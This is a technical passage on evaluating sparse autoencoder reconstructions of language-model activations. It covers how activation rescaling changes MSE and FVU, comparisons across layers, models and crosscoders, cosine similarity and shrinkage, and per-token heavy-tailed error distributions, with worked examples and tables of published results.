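A sensible report therefore gives $w_1$, the FVU along PC1 and the content FVU as separate numbers. To find out whether the error along PC1 matters, an evaluator can measure the model's loss twice, once with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in and once with the same reconstruction after restoring its true PC1 component. If restoring it lowers the loss noticeably, the FVU along PC1 is too large for that model, even if it is tiny.

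## Rescaling activations and comparing layers or models

Most researchers rescale activations before training an SAE, and some report the error on the rescaled activations. "Normalization" may mean multiplying all activations by one number, subtracting a mean, or scaling every token's activation vector to the same length. Multiplying by one number has no effect on the fraction of variance unexplained, but scaling every vector to the same length can change it by a factor of ten or more.

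### How each operation affects the score

Multiplying every activation and its reconstruction by a constant $c$ makes every error vector $c$ times as long, so the MSE becomes $c^2$ times as large. The variance grows by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|cx - c\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|cx - c\bar{x}\|^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The constant $c$ matters more during training. The squared error scales with $c^2$, an L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' values) scales with $c$, and an L0 penalty (the number of active latents) doesn't change. So if activations at one layer are 10 times as long as at another, then with the same coefficient $\lambda$, an L1 penalty is 10 times weaker relative to the error and an L0 penalty is 100 times weaker.

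Subtracting the mean activation $\bar{x}$ from every activation and reconstruction changes neither the errors nor the distances from the mean, so MSE and pooled FVU stay the same. Only measures taken from the origin, such as the uncentred FVU, change. Some researchers instead subtract from each token's activation the average of its $d$ entries, as LayerNorm does. This removes the activation's component along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so it can change the FVU.

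Dividing each activation and its reconstruction by the activation's own length turns the squared error at token $t$ into $\|e_t\|^2/\|x_t\|^2$. Let $m$ be the average of the resulting unit vectors. Their average squared distance from $m$ is $1 - \|m\|^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{unit}} = \frac{1}{1-\|m\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\|e_t\|^2}{\|x_t\|^2}$$

Dividing each token's activation by its length makes every token's relative error count equally, instead of in proportion to the token's squared length. If we subtract $\bar{x}$ before dividing, the MSE of the result is exactly the per-token FVU.

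### Published conventions

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes multiplying the whole dataset by a single constant so that the average norm is $\sqrt{d}$, to make $\lambda$ comparable across transformers of different sizes. The SAEs and crosscoders in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) use the same rule. The 2024 notes list a "normalized MSE" for each SAE, such as 0.163 for one with 33 active latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, but give no formula.

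In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and stated the normalization rule differently, requiring an average squared norm of $d$. The two versions agree only if all tokens have the same norm. They reported error as variance explained, which was at least 65%, and cautioned that their L1 coefficient of 5 is meaningful only under their normalization.

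For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues divided activations by a constant so that their average squared norm was 1. This makes the MSE equal to the uncentred FVU, whose denominator is the average squared norm. As their main measure of fidelity, they reported how much the language model's loss increases when the reconstructions replace the original activations. They reported the FVU relative to predicting the mean as a secondary measure.

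After training, they built the constant into the weights so that users could feed in raw activations. If $C$ is the number by which they had divided the activations, the released SAE computes

$$z' = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{C\theta}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{raw}} + C(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{raw}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + C\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\theta$ holds the thresholds from training. The same latents are active as before, with values $C$ times as large, so L0 and FVU don't change. Anyone who normalizes activations again before using these SAEs will get a bad score, since the inputs will no longer match the thresholds and biases.

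Gao and colleagues at OpenAI subtracted the mean of each token's activation vector from its entries and scaled the result to length 1, both before encoding and before computing the error. Their "normalized MSE" is the FVU of these rescaled activations. Gemma Scope's FVU weights tokens differently because it keeps their relative lengths.

### Converting one SAE's error

The two-group example used earlier for outlier tokens shows how much the convention matters. Suppose 99% of tokens have length 60 and point in directions that average out to zero, while the other 1% all lie at a single point 3,000 from the origin. The average norm is then 89.4 and the average squared norm is 93,564. An SAE has a squared error of 540 on each ordinary token, which is 15% of the token's squared length, and 900 on each outlier, or 0.01%. Its MSE in the original units is

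$$0.99 \times 540 + 0.01 \times 900 = 543.6$$

With Gemma Scope's scaling, the MSE is 543.6/93,564, or 0.0058. Rescaling to an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$, with $d = 768$, multiplies the original MSE by $768/89.4^2$, which gives 52.2.

| Scaling | MSE | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 543.6 | 0.59% |
| Average squared norm of 1 (Lieberum and colleagues) | 0.0058 | 0.59% |
| Average squared norm of $d$ (Templeton and colleagues) | 4.46 | 0.59% |
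| Average norm of $\sqrt{d}$ (Anthropic) | 52.2 | 0.59% |
| Every token scaled to length 1 | 0.149 | 14.9% |

The outliers make the MSE under Anthropic's two rules differ by a factor of almost 12. Without them, the two figures would be the same.

Converting between the first four rows requires only the average norm and the average squared norm. Converting to the last row requires the error and norm of every token. For example, another SAE could reproduce the ordinary tokens exactly and have a squared error of 54,360 on each outlier. It would have the same MSE (543.6) and FVU (0.59%), but with every token scaled to norm 1, its FVU would be 0.006% instead of 14.9%.

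### Scoring and training on unit-length activations

Per-token scaling also explains why the ratio of content to total FVU for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE fell from 10.9 to 1.03 when Delisle and Tan scored the same dictionary on normalized activations. This ratio can't exceed $1/(1-w_1)$, so a value of 10.9 means PC1 must account for more than 90% of the variance in the original units.

Training on normalized activations might still produce a better dictionary. Delisle and Tan tested two kinds of normalization. The unit-norm version subtracted the mean activation and scaled each token's activation vector to length 1. The coordinate-norm version also subtracted the average of each vector's entries. Before scoring, they used the saved lengths and averages to restore the reconstructions to the original units. They did not report unit-norm results for Qwen or Gemma.

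| Model | Content FVU: standard | Content FVU: unit norm | Content FVU: coordinate norm | Loss with SAE: standard | Loss with SAE: unit norm | Loss with SAE: coordinate norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 4.114 | 4.129 | 4.129 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.196 | 3.193 | 3.201 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | – | 19.5% | 3.042 | – | 3.038 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | – | 47.4% | 2.505 | – | 2.656 |

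Normalization made little difference in three models and clearly hurt in Qwen. One possible reason is that training on activations of equal length puts less pressure on the SAE to reconstruct Qwen's enormous outliers precisely, and a small relative error on those tokens becomes a large absolute error when their original lengths are restored. The model's loss also rose, so the damage isn't only due to how the FVU weights tokens.

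### Comparing layers

Raw MSE can't be compared across layers, because activation norms usually grow as each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues note that norms can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. If activations have norm 10 in one layer and 100 in another, an MSE of 20 in the first is a larger relative error (20% of the squared norm) than an MSE of 1,000 in the second (10%).

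The FVU corrects for overall size, but not for how the variance is distributed. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance in Pythia-160M is far higher in the middle of the model than at either end. The last column below gives the content FVU of a hypothetical SAE that has a total FVU of 5% at every point and reconstructs PC1 perfectly.

| Point in the model | PC1's share of variance | Content FVU if total FVU is 5% |
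|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| After the third layer | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| After the fifth layer | 93.3% | 74% |
| After the eleventh layer | 45.4% | 9.2% |
| After the twelfth and last layer | 64.0% | 13.9% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 5.3% |

The same score can therefore mean that the SAE captured about 95% of the variance outside PC1 or only about 25% of it. PC1's share of the variance drops from 64% to 6% in one step at the end, where the model's own normalization rescales each token separately.

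The ranking of layers can change as well. These are Delisle and Tan's results for three Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, each with about 16,000 latents:

| Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 114 | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| 21 | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| 35 | 122 | 25.1% | 26.3% |

Layer 21 has the best total FVU and the worst content FVU, even though its SAE uses slightly more active latents than the others. Someone comparing how well SAEs reconstruct each layer would draw opposite conclusions about layer 21 from the two columns.

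Even when two scores measure the same kind of variance, equal errors can affect the model differently. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs, but that splicing in the reconstructions consistently raised the model's loss more for the residual stream. Their explanation is that the output of one attention or feed-forward layer is usually a small part of the stream, so a large relative error in it is still a small error in what later layers receive. An error of the same relative size in the residual stream affects everything the earlier layers have passed on.

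### Comparing models

Models differ in width as well as in how their variance is distributed. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same normalized MSE. Delisle and Tan's Pythia SAEs also have higher content errors in larger models, although each dictionary is four times as wide as the activation. The table compares these SAEs with the adaptive PCA baseline, both tested on activations from the training set.

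| Model | 64 as a share of $d$ | Content FVU, adaptive PCA | Content FVU, SAE | SAE error as a share of PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.5% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 55% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.3% | 30.4% | 15.1% | 50% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.1% | 52.8% | 22.9% | 43% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 28.2% | 44% |

The SAE for the smallest model has the lowest content FVU of the four, but it improves on PCA the least. Using 64 coefficients means having one for every eight dimensions in Pythia-70M but fewer than one for every sixty in Pythia-6.9B, so much of the rise in error may come from having fewer coefficients per dimension rather than from worse dictionaries. Comparing each SAE to a baseline with the same number of coefficients helps separate these explanations.

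Researchers also test one SAE on two versions of a model. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the version tuned to follow instructions. Splicing in these SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than splicing in SAEs trained on the tuned model, but the gap in FVU was larger. They speculate that tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction, so missing them raises the FVU more than the loss.

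They also tried rescaling the tuned model's activations to match the base model's average norm. L0 fell, and the trade-off between sparsity and error got very slightly worse. Multiplying by a constant affected the score because the SAE's thresholds and biases stayed the same. The constant cancels only if the reconstruction scales by the same factor as the activation.

### Combining scores from crosscoders

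A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from one shared code. The sets may come from different layers or different models, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each. If output $\ell$ has variance $V_\ell$ and its own $\mathrm{FVU}_\ell$, joining all the outputs into one long vector gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\sum_\ell V_\ell\,\mathrm{FVU}_\ell}{\sum_\ell V_\ell}$$

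Suppose an early layer has a variance of 100 and a late layer has 10,000. If the crosscoder leaves 10% of the early layer's variance and 2% of the late layer's unexplained, the joint FVU is 2.1%. If it instead explains none of the early layer's variance, the joint FVU rises only to 3.0%. A plain average of the two layers' FVUs rises from 6% to 51%, which makes the failure obvious but doesn't show which layer it is in.

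Scaling each output to the same variance before joining them makes the joint FVU equal to the plain average of their separate FVUs. Anthropic's rule comes close to this if applied to each output separately. However, it equalises average norms, and two layers with equal average norms can still have different variances around their means. The safest approach is to publish a separate FVU for each output and average them only if they are similar.

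A crosscoder's outputs share latents, so they aren't independent even when scored separately. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, using one scale for both outputs and computing the FVU in the original units. When both sets were identical copies of layer 12, the content FVU was 36.6%. Doubling the PC1 component in the second copy raised it to 44.5%, although everything outside PC1 was unchanged. With PC1 routed around the crosscoder, the figures were 27.5% and 30.5%. A dominant direction in one output can thus worsen the reconstruction of other directions, even when the score excludes the dominant one.

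### What to hold fixed

A comparison of two SAEs at the same layer of the same model needs to use the same evaluation tokens, formula, per-token scaling and L0. A comparison of training methods also needs the same dictionary width and amount of training data. Rescaling all activations by a global constant matters only if the score is raw MSE, and then both errors should be converted to the same units.

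Comparisons between layers also need the content FVU and PC1's share at each layer. The token filter should remove the same positions at every layer. A norm cutoff chosen separately for each layer may remove outliers at a middle layer and nothing at an early one, so the scores would be computed on different tokens.

Comparisons between models should use the same text rather than the same number of tokens, because tokenizers divide text differently. In Delisle and Tan's evaluation, the same 256 validation sequences produced 17,558 next-token predictions in GPT-2 and 18,097 in the Gemma models. The start token should be treated the same way in both models, even if only one adds it by default. Using a single L0 is unfair when models have different widths, because the same number of latents is a different share of $d$ in each. It is better to plot content FVU against L0 for each model, beside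 a PCA curve at the same number of coefficients.

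## Measuring angle and relative error

A reconstruction can differ from the original activation in direction, length, or both, and squared error combines these differences into one number. Some papers therefore report cosine similarity, which measures only direction, alongside variance explained.

### Cosine, norm ratio and relative error

The cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction is

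$$c = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The norm ratio $r = \|\hat{x}\|/\|x\|$ compares their lengths, and the relative error is $\|e\|/\|x\|$. Expanding $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ and dividing by $\|x\|^2$ links all three:

$$\frac{\|e\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = 1 - 2rc + r^2$$

If the cosine is 0.95, a reconstruction of the right length ($r = 1$) has a relative squared error of 1 − 1.9 + 1 = 0.10. A reconstruction that is 10% too short ($r = 0.9$) has the same error, 1 − 1.71 + 0.81 = 0.10. Because cosine and relative error together can leave two possible lengths, a reader needs the norm ratio and either of the other two numbers.

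For a given cosine, the error is smallest when $r = c$, where the relative squared error is $1 - c^2$. Cosines that sound close to perfect allow large errors:

| Cosine | Angle | Smallest relative squared error | Smallest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 19% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 36% | 60% |

The identity holds for each token but only approximately for averages over tokens, because the average of $rc$ is not the product of the average $r$ and the average $c$.

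### Shrinkage

Early SAEs produced reconstructions that were systematically too short, which is called shrinkage. The L1 penalty causes this because it increases with the size of each latent's value. For a single latent with a unit-length direction, if the activation contains an amount $a$ of that direction, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the latent's value. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a latent that should have the value 10 gets 9, and one that should have the value 2 gets 1.

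Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a measure of this fault. Their relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ is the number by which one should divide every reconstruction to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

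A $\gamma$ of 1 means no bias, and a $\gamma$ below 1 means shrinkage. For a single token, $\gamma = r/c$. In the example with a cosine of 0.95, the best length for the reconstruction is 0.95 times that of the activation. The reconstruction with $r = 0.9$ is therefore too short ($\gamma = 0.947$), and the one with $r = 1$ is too long ($\gamma = 1.053$).

An imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than its activation, because part of it points in a wrong direction and shortening it reduces the error from that part. When $\gamma = 1$, the mean squared length of the reconstructions equals that of the activations minus the MSE. An average norm ratio slightly below 1 therefore does not by itself indicate shrinkage.

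To remove the bias, Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into one path that selects the active latents and another that sets their values, and applied the L1 penalty only to the first. On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, these gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1. Ordinary SAEs had values below 1, which fell further as the penalty grew.

Correcting the lengths accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Freezing an ordinary SAE's directions and learning a new scale and offset for each latent removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap in loss recovered. The L1 penalty apparently also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

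Shrinkage should be less of a problem in newer designs. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that ReLU SAEs correspond to an L1 penalty, whereas TopK and JumpReLU SAEs correspond to an L0 penalty. An L0 penalty depends only on how many latents are active, so shrinking an active latent's value doesn't lower the penalty.

Reconstructions can also be too long. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained an SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that distributes active latents across a batch of tokens. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations.

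Because $\gamma$ is a ratio of averages, long tokens dominate it as they dominate the pooled FVU. In the earlier example, 99% of tokens have length 60 and 1% have length 3,000. An SAE that reproduces the outliers exactly but halves the length of every ordinary token has a $\gamma$ of 0.99. The median norm ratio is 0.5, which reveals the shrinkage, so evaluators should report it with $\gamma$.

### What the next layer receives

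The main argument for cosine is that RMSNorm, apart from its learned gain, passes on only the activation's direction. Applying the identity to two vectors of equal length gives the relative squared difference between the layer's original input and the one it gets from the reconstruction:

$$\left\| \frac{x}{\|x\|} - \frac{\hat{x}}{\|\hat{x}\|} \right\|^2 = 2(1 - c)$$

A reconstruction with the right direction but half the right length has a relative squared error of 25%, yet the normalized input to the next layer is unchanged. An evaluator can account for the normalization gain $g$ by computing the cosine between $g \odot x$ and $g \odot \hat{x}$. If the model uses LayerNorm, the evaluator should subtract the mean of each vector's entries before multiplying by $g$.

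Naihin and Stambler tested how much direction and norm matter without using an SAE. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B. They gave one token's activation either the direction or the norm of the other's, kept the other property unchanged, and measured the KL divergence at the model's output. Swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping norms. By layer, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560.

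Their other tests gave much smaller ratios. At layer 9, replacing a token's direction with a random one changed the output 2.2 times as much as multiplying its norm by factors between 0.5 and 5. The ratio was 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27. Another comparison at layer 18 gave a ratio of about 10. One likely reason for the difference is that two random tokens usually have similar norms, so swapping their norms changes little, while swapping their directions replaces everything the token represents.

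In all the tests, direction matters more than length. But none compares a small error in direction with a length error of the same size, which is the comparison needed to judge a reconstruction. An SAE with a cosine of 0.95 turns an activation by 18 degrees, a much smaller change than replacing its direction with that of an unrelated token.

### An encoder that learns how much length to use

The same argument applies to how an SAE chooses its latents. An ordinary encoder scores a latent by the inner product of the activation with the latent's encoder vector, so doubling the activation's length doubles the score. Naihin and Stambler replaced this score with

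$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, and the exponent $a$ and scale $b$ are learned parameters. The score depends only on the angle when $a = 0$ and is an ordinary inner product, up to a constant, when $a = 1$. One version has a single exponent for all latents, and another has a separate one for each. The decoder and the squared-error loss stay the same.

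The SAE still needs a way to restore the activation's length. A first attempt used plain cosine scores with no learned scale. It left 97% of latents dead and explained less than 1% of the variance, because the values in the code could not exceed about 1 while the activations had norms in the hundreds.

The main comparison used 500 million tokens and 65,536 latents, of which an average of 80 were active, with three training runs per design. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of the best single latent for each task, averaged over eight SAEBench datasets.

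| Measure | Standard encoder | One shared exponent | One exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Single-latent probing accuracy | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Latents an AI judge could explain | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Learned exponent | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

The scores for the effect on the model's output were also nearly equal, so neither variance explained nor splicing would have revealed the difference of 14 percentage points in how well single latents matched labelled concepts. The largest gains were in identifying languages (from 64% to 99% with one exponent per latent) and programming languages (from 52% to 81%). Without those two datasets, the gain was still 9 points.

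A further test suggests much of the gain comes from how the encoder scores latents rather than from the directions in the dictionary. In a shorter training run, Naihin and Stambler switched a standard SAE to the cosine score without changing its weights. Probing accuracy rose from 69% to 76%, matching an SAE trained with that score, but FVE fell from 71% to 60%. Switching the cosine-trained SAE to the standard score lowered both. So the cosine score picks latents that are better for classification, but the SAE has to be trained with that score to reconstruct well.

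The low exponents are weaker evidence that length is useless than they appear. Training started at $a = 0$, and the average exponent at layer 27 rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so it might have risen further with more training. However, no latent's exponent exceeded 0.5, so none came close to an ordinary inner product.

These results also do not validate cosine similarity as a score for reconstructions. The encoder uses the angle between an activation and each latent's encoder vector, while the reconstruction score uses the angle between the activation and its full reconstruction. All the SAEs in the comparison were trained on squared error, and FVE did not clearly distinguish the better ones.

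### Where length still counts

The length of a reconstruction affects later layers through the residual stream. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 2). The result, (10, 2), points 11 degrees away from the original direction. If an SAE reconstructs the activation as (5, 0), the cosine is exactly 1, but when the layer adds the same (0, 2), the result, (5, 2), points 22 degrees away. The cosine between the two streams is now 0.98. Each further layer adds its output to a stream that is too short, so the new outputs have too much influence on the stream's direction.

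This also explains why direction mattered more at deeper layers in the swap experiment. After layer 27, few layers remain that can turn an error in length into an error in direction.

Another test by Naihin and Stambler found that length was informative at some layers. They deleted a standard SAE's decoder directions from the activations one at a time and measured the change in the model's output at each token. They then compared how well the activation's cosine with the direction and its inner product with the direction predicted that change. Cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of directions at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In Pythia-2.8B, it was better for all of them at layer 8 but only 40% at layer 24. The test somewhat favours the inner product, because a deletion removes exactly that amount.

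The reason for the difference remains unclear. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the mean subtraction in LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, preserves some information about length, but LayerNorm divides out a vector's length just as completely as RMSNorm does.

Sentiment was an exception to the probing gains. On Amazon reviews, the standard encoder reached 91.5% and the encoder with one exponent per latent reached 88.0%. Naihin and Stambler take this as a sign that length carries information about sentiment. But the encoder with a shared exponent reached 92.4%, so the drop may come more from that one design than from removing length.

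Like MSE, cosine similarity doesn't account for which directions the model uses. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the model's output, and the reconstructions had much lower cosine similarity to the original activations than the ordinary SAE's did. Splicing either kind of reconstruction into the model raised its loss by a similar amount.

### A shared mean inflates cosine

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so a component shared by all activations raises it. Suppose half the tokens have activation (10, 1) and half have (10, −1), and an SAE reconstructs every one as (10, 0). Each reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.995, but the pooled FVE is zero because the SAE has lost everything that distinguishes the tokens.

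Real activations share a substantial mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) clustered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M and found that subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. For the image model DINOv2, the average fell from 0.298 to about zero.

We can roughly estimate the score of a constant reconstruction from these figures. If the average cosine between pairs of vectors is $p$, a fixed vector pointing along their average direction has an average cosine of about $\sqrt{p}$ with them. For the Pythia centres, that is 0.60, so a reported cosine of 0.8 should be compared with about 0.6, not with zero. Computing this baseline for the actual tokens takes one line of code.

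Subtracting the mean from both the activation and the reconstruction removes the inflation only if the mean is representative of the tokens being scored. In the two-group example, the outliers distort the overall mean, and subtracting it raises the average cosine between two unrelated ordinary tokens from 0 to about 0.2. Here too, the mean should come from the ordinary tokens alone.

A centred reconstruction can also have length zero, as in the example with (10, 0), and its cosine is then undefined. Counting the cosine as zero is best, because leaving such tokens out would remove the SAE's most complete failures from the average.

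Whether to subtract the mean before computing the cosine depends on what is being measured. Evaluators should keep the mean when measuring how close the next layer's input is to the original, because RMSNorm measures length from the origin. They should subtract it when measuring how much of the difference between tokens the SAE captures. A paper that reports only one cosine should specify whether it is centred.

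### A few large dimensions

Cosine adds up the products of matching entries, so large entries count most. For example, if an activation has one entry of 100 and 767 entries of size 1, a reconstruction that keeps the large entry and sets the others to zero has a cosine of 0.96.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in transformer language models. A few dimensions with means far from zero and high variance, which they called rogue dimensions, completely dominated cosine similarity between activations. They examined three remedies:

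- Standardization subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
- A method called all-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath had proposed for word vectors, subtracts the mean and removes the first few principal components. Its inventors suggested removing about one for every hundred dimensions.
- Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the entries instead of their values. It needs no statistics from other tokens, but the rogue dimensions still tend to occupy the highest or lowest ranks.

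Standardization changes some cosine rankings more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked pairs of phrases by cosine before and after standardization. The correlation between the two rankings was usually between 0.86 and 0.98, but it was only 0.65 for Llama 2 on English sentences with little context.

For SAE reconstructions, the cosine matches content FVU most closely when PC1 is first removed from both vectors. Like the per-dimension FVU, standardization depends on the coordinate axes and magnifies errors in nearly constant dimensions. Centring alone is enough only when the large entries are the same at every ordinary token.

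### Using cosine beside FVU

After centring, cosine often adds little to a per-token FVU. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports both for six SAE designs on centred and normalized activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. In 17 of the 18 cases, the FVU is within 0.004 of $1 - c^2$, the smallest FVU possible when the cosine is $c$. In those 17 cases, the SAEs had learned nearly the best length for each reconstruction, so a reader could work out either number from the other.

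On Gemma-4, H-SAE had the best cosine of the six designs (0.945) but the worst FVU (0.217). With that cosine, the FVU could have been as low as 0.107. If the length error were the same for every token, the identity would put the norm ratio at about 0.61 or 1.28, and multiplying the reconstructions by a constant would give H-SAE the lowest FVU of the six. The two scores may instead have been computed on differently centred vectors. Either way, an FVU far above $1 - c^2$ is a reason to check the norm ratios before concluding that the dictionary is poor.

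Cosine and a pooled FVE can diverge further because an average cosine counts every token equally. Luo and colleagues report an FVE of 0.94 and a cosine of 0.95 for a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M, and 0.73 and 0.89 for one on Gemma-2-2B. The unexplained variance is 4.5 times as large in Gemma, but $1 - c^2$ is only about twice as large. Outlier tokens that are easy to reconstruct probably raise the FVE in Pythia, and the mean activation probably keeps the cosine high in Gemma.

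Each token's cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the few tokens with enormous norms have limited influence on the average. However, a direction that is dominant at every token can still dominate the average, and the average doesn't identify the directions that later layers use. The most useful measures to report alongside an FVU are the centred cosine and the median norm ratio, both computed without the outlier tokens, and the uncentred cosine that the mean activation alone would achieve.

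## Looking at error token by token

SAE evaluations compute an error for every token but usually keep only the average. Suppose 99 tokens have a squared error of 1 and one token has a squared error of 101. The average is 2, which is twice the error on most tokens and about a fiftieth of the error on the last one. An SAE with a squared error of 2 on every token would have the same MSE. The first SAE has a serious fault on one token, which a researcher could find and perhaps fix, while the second is moderately worse on the other 99.

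Rare large errors also make the measured average unreliable. If 1% of tokens have an error of 101 and the rest have an error of 1, a random sample of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no large errors, which gives an MSE of 1. It has a 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an MSE of 2, and a 26% chance of containing more, which gives 3 or above. Real evaluations use far more tokens, but tokens from the same document resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens from 100 documents provide less information than 100,000 independent ones.

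### Heavy tails

Let $R$ be the squared error of a randomly chosen token. Its distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function:

$$\lim_{r\to\infty} e^{\lambda r}\,P(R > r) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

A standard example is the power law $P(R > r) = (r_0/r)^{\alpha}$, where $r_0$ is the smallest possible error. Smaller values of $\alpha$ give heavier tails. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance of $R$ is infinite, and the usual error bars for an average no longer apply.

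The share of total error that comes from the worst 1% of tokens shows how much these distributions differ:

| Distribution of squared error | Share from the worst 1% of tokens |
|---|---|
| Same error on every token | 1% |
| Exponential | 5.6% |
| Power law, $\alpha = 2$ | 10% |
| Power law, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 21.5% |
| 99 tokens with error 1, one with error 101 | 50.5% |

The last row isn't strictly heavy-tailed, because no error exceeds 101, but it is more concentrated than either power law. Every finite evaluation also has a largest error, so data alone cannot establish how the tail behaves beyond it. Different distributions can also look alike over the range an evaluation covers. Reporting how much the largest errors contribute is therefore more useful than naming a distribution.

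### What to report

Quantiles are the simplest addition to an average. The median describes a typical token, and the 99th and 99.9th percentiles describe the tail. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives average errors in its main results tables, but its appendix lists the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for all its scalar metrics. This is good practice, but those three percentiles would still miss a fault that affects 1% of tokens, as in the 100-token example, where all three equal 1.

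A histogram can reveal a separate group of badly reconstructed tokens that a short list of quantiles would miss. The error axis should be logarithmic, because a linear axis long enough for the largest errors squeezes all the ordinary tokens into the first bar. The token-count axis should be logarithmic too, or bars containing few tokens will be too short to see.

The share of error from the worst 1% of tokens is the sum of their errors divided by the total error. With 100,000 tokens, that sum includes 1,000 errors, while the 99.9th percentile depends on roughly the hundredth-largest error. Resampling whole documents estimates the uncertainty better than resampling single tokens.

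All these measures depend on whether the error is absolute or relative. Squared error ranks activations with large norms highest, while $\|e\|^2/\|x\|^2$ measures the error relative to each activation's squared norm. Definitions of relative error also vary. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) calls the unsquared ratio $\|e\|/\|x\|$ "normalized MSE", so 10% on its scale is 1% on the squared scale.

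To find out which tokens make up the tail, an evaluator can group them by norm, position or frequency. Let $E_g$ be the sum of squared errors in group $g$, $V_g$ the sum of its tokens' squared distances from the overall mean, and $V$ the total of these distances over all groups. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g \frac{V_g}{V}\cdot\frac{E_g}{V_g}$$

A table with each group's share of the tokens, of $V$ and of the error shows how much each group contributes to the pooled score. As with batches, the contributions add up to the pooled score only if every group uses the same overall mean.

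A researcher can calculate every measure above without running the model a second time if the program saves each token's squared error, norm, squared distance from the mean, position and token ID.

### Error on large-norm tokens

Delisle and Tan measured the squared error outside PC1 separately for large-norm and ordinary tokens, using 200,000 tokens per model. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

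| Model | Large-norm tokens | Mean error, large-norm | Mean error, ordinary | Share of error from large-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.40% | 247 | 576 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.87% | 159 | 385 | 1.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.88% | 21,004 | 1,167 | 26% |

Whether large-norm activations have large reconstruction errors depends on the model. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the SAEs reconstruct the largest-norm activations with less than half the squared error of ordinary ones, even in absolute units. In Qwen, the error on large-norm activations is 18 times as large as on ordinary ones.

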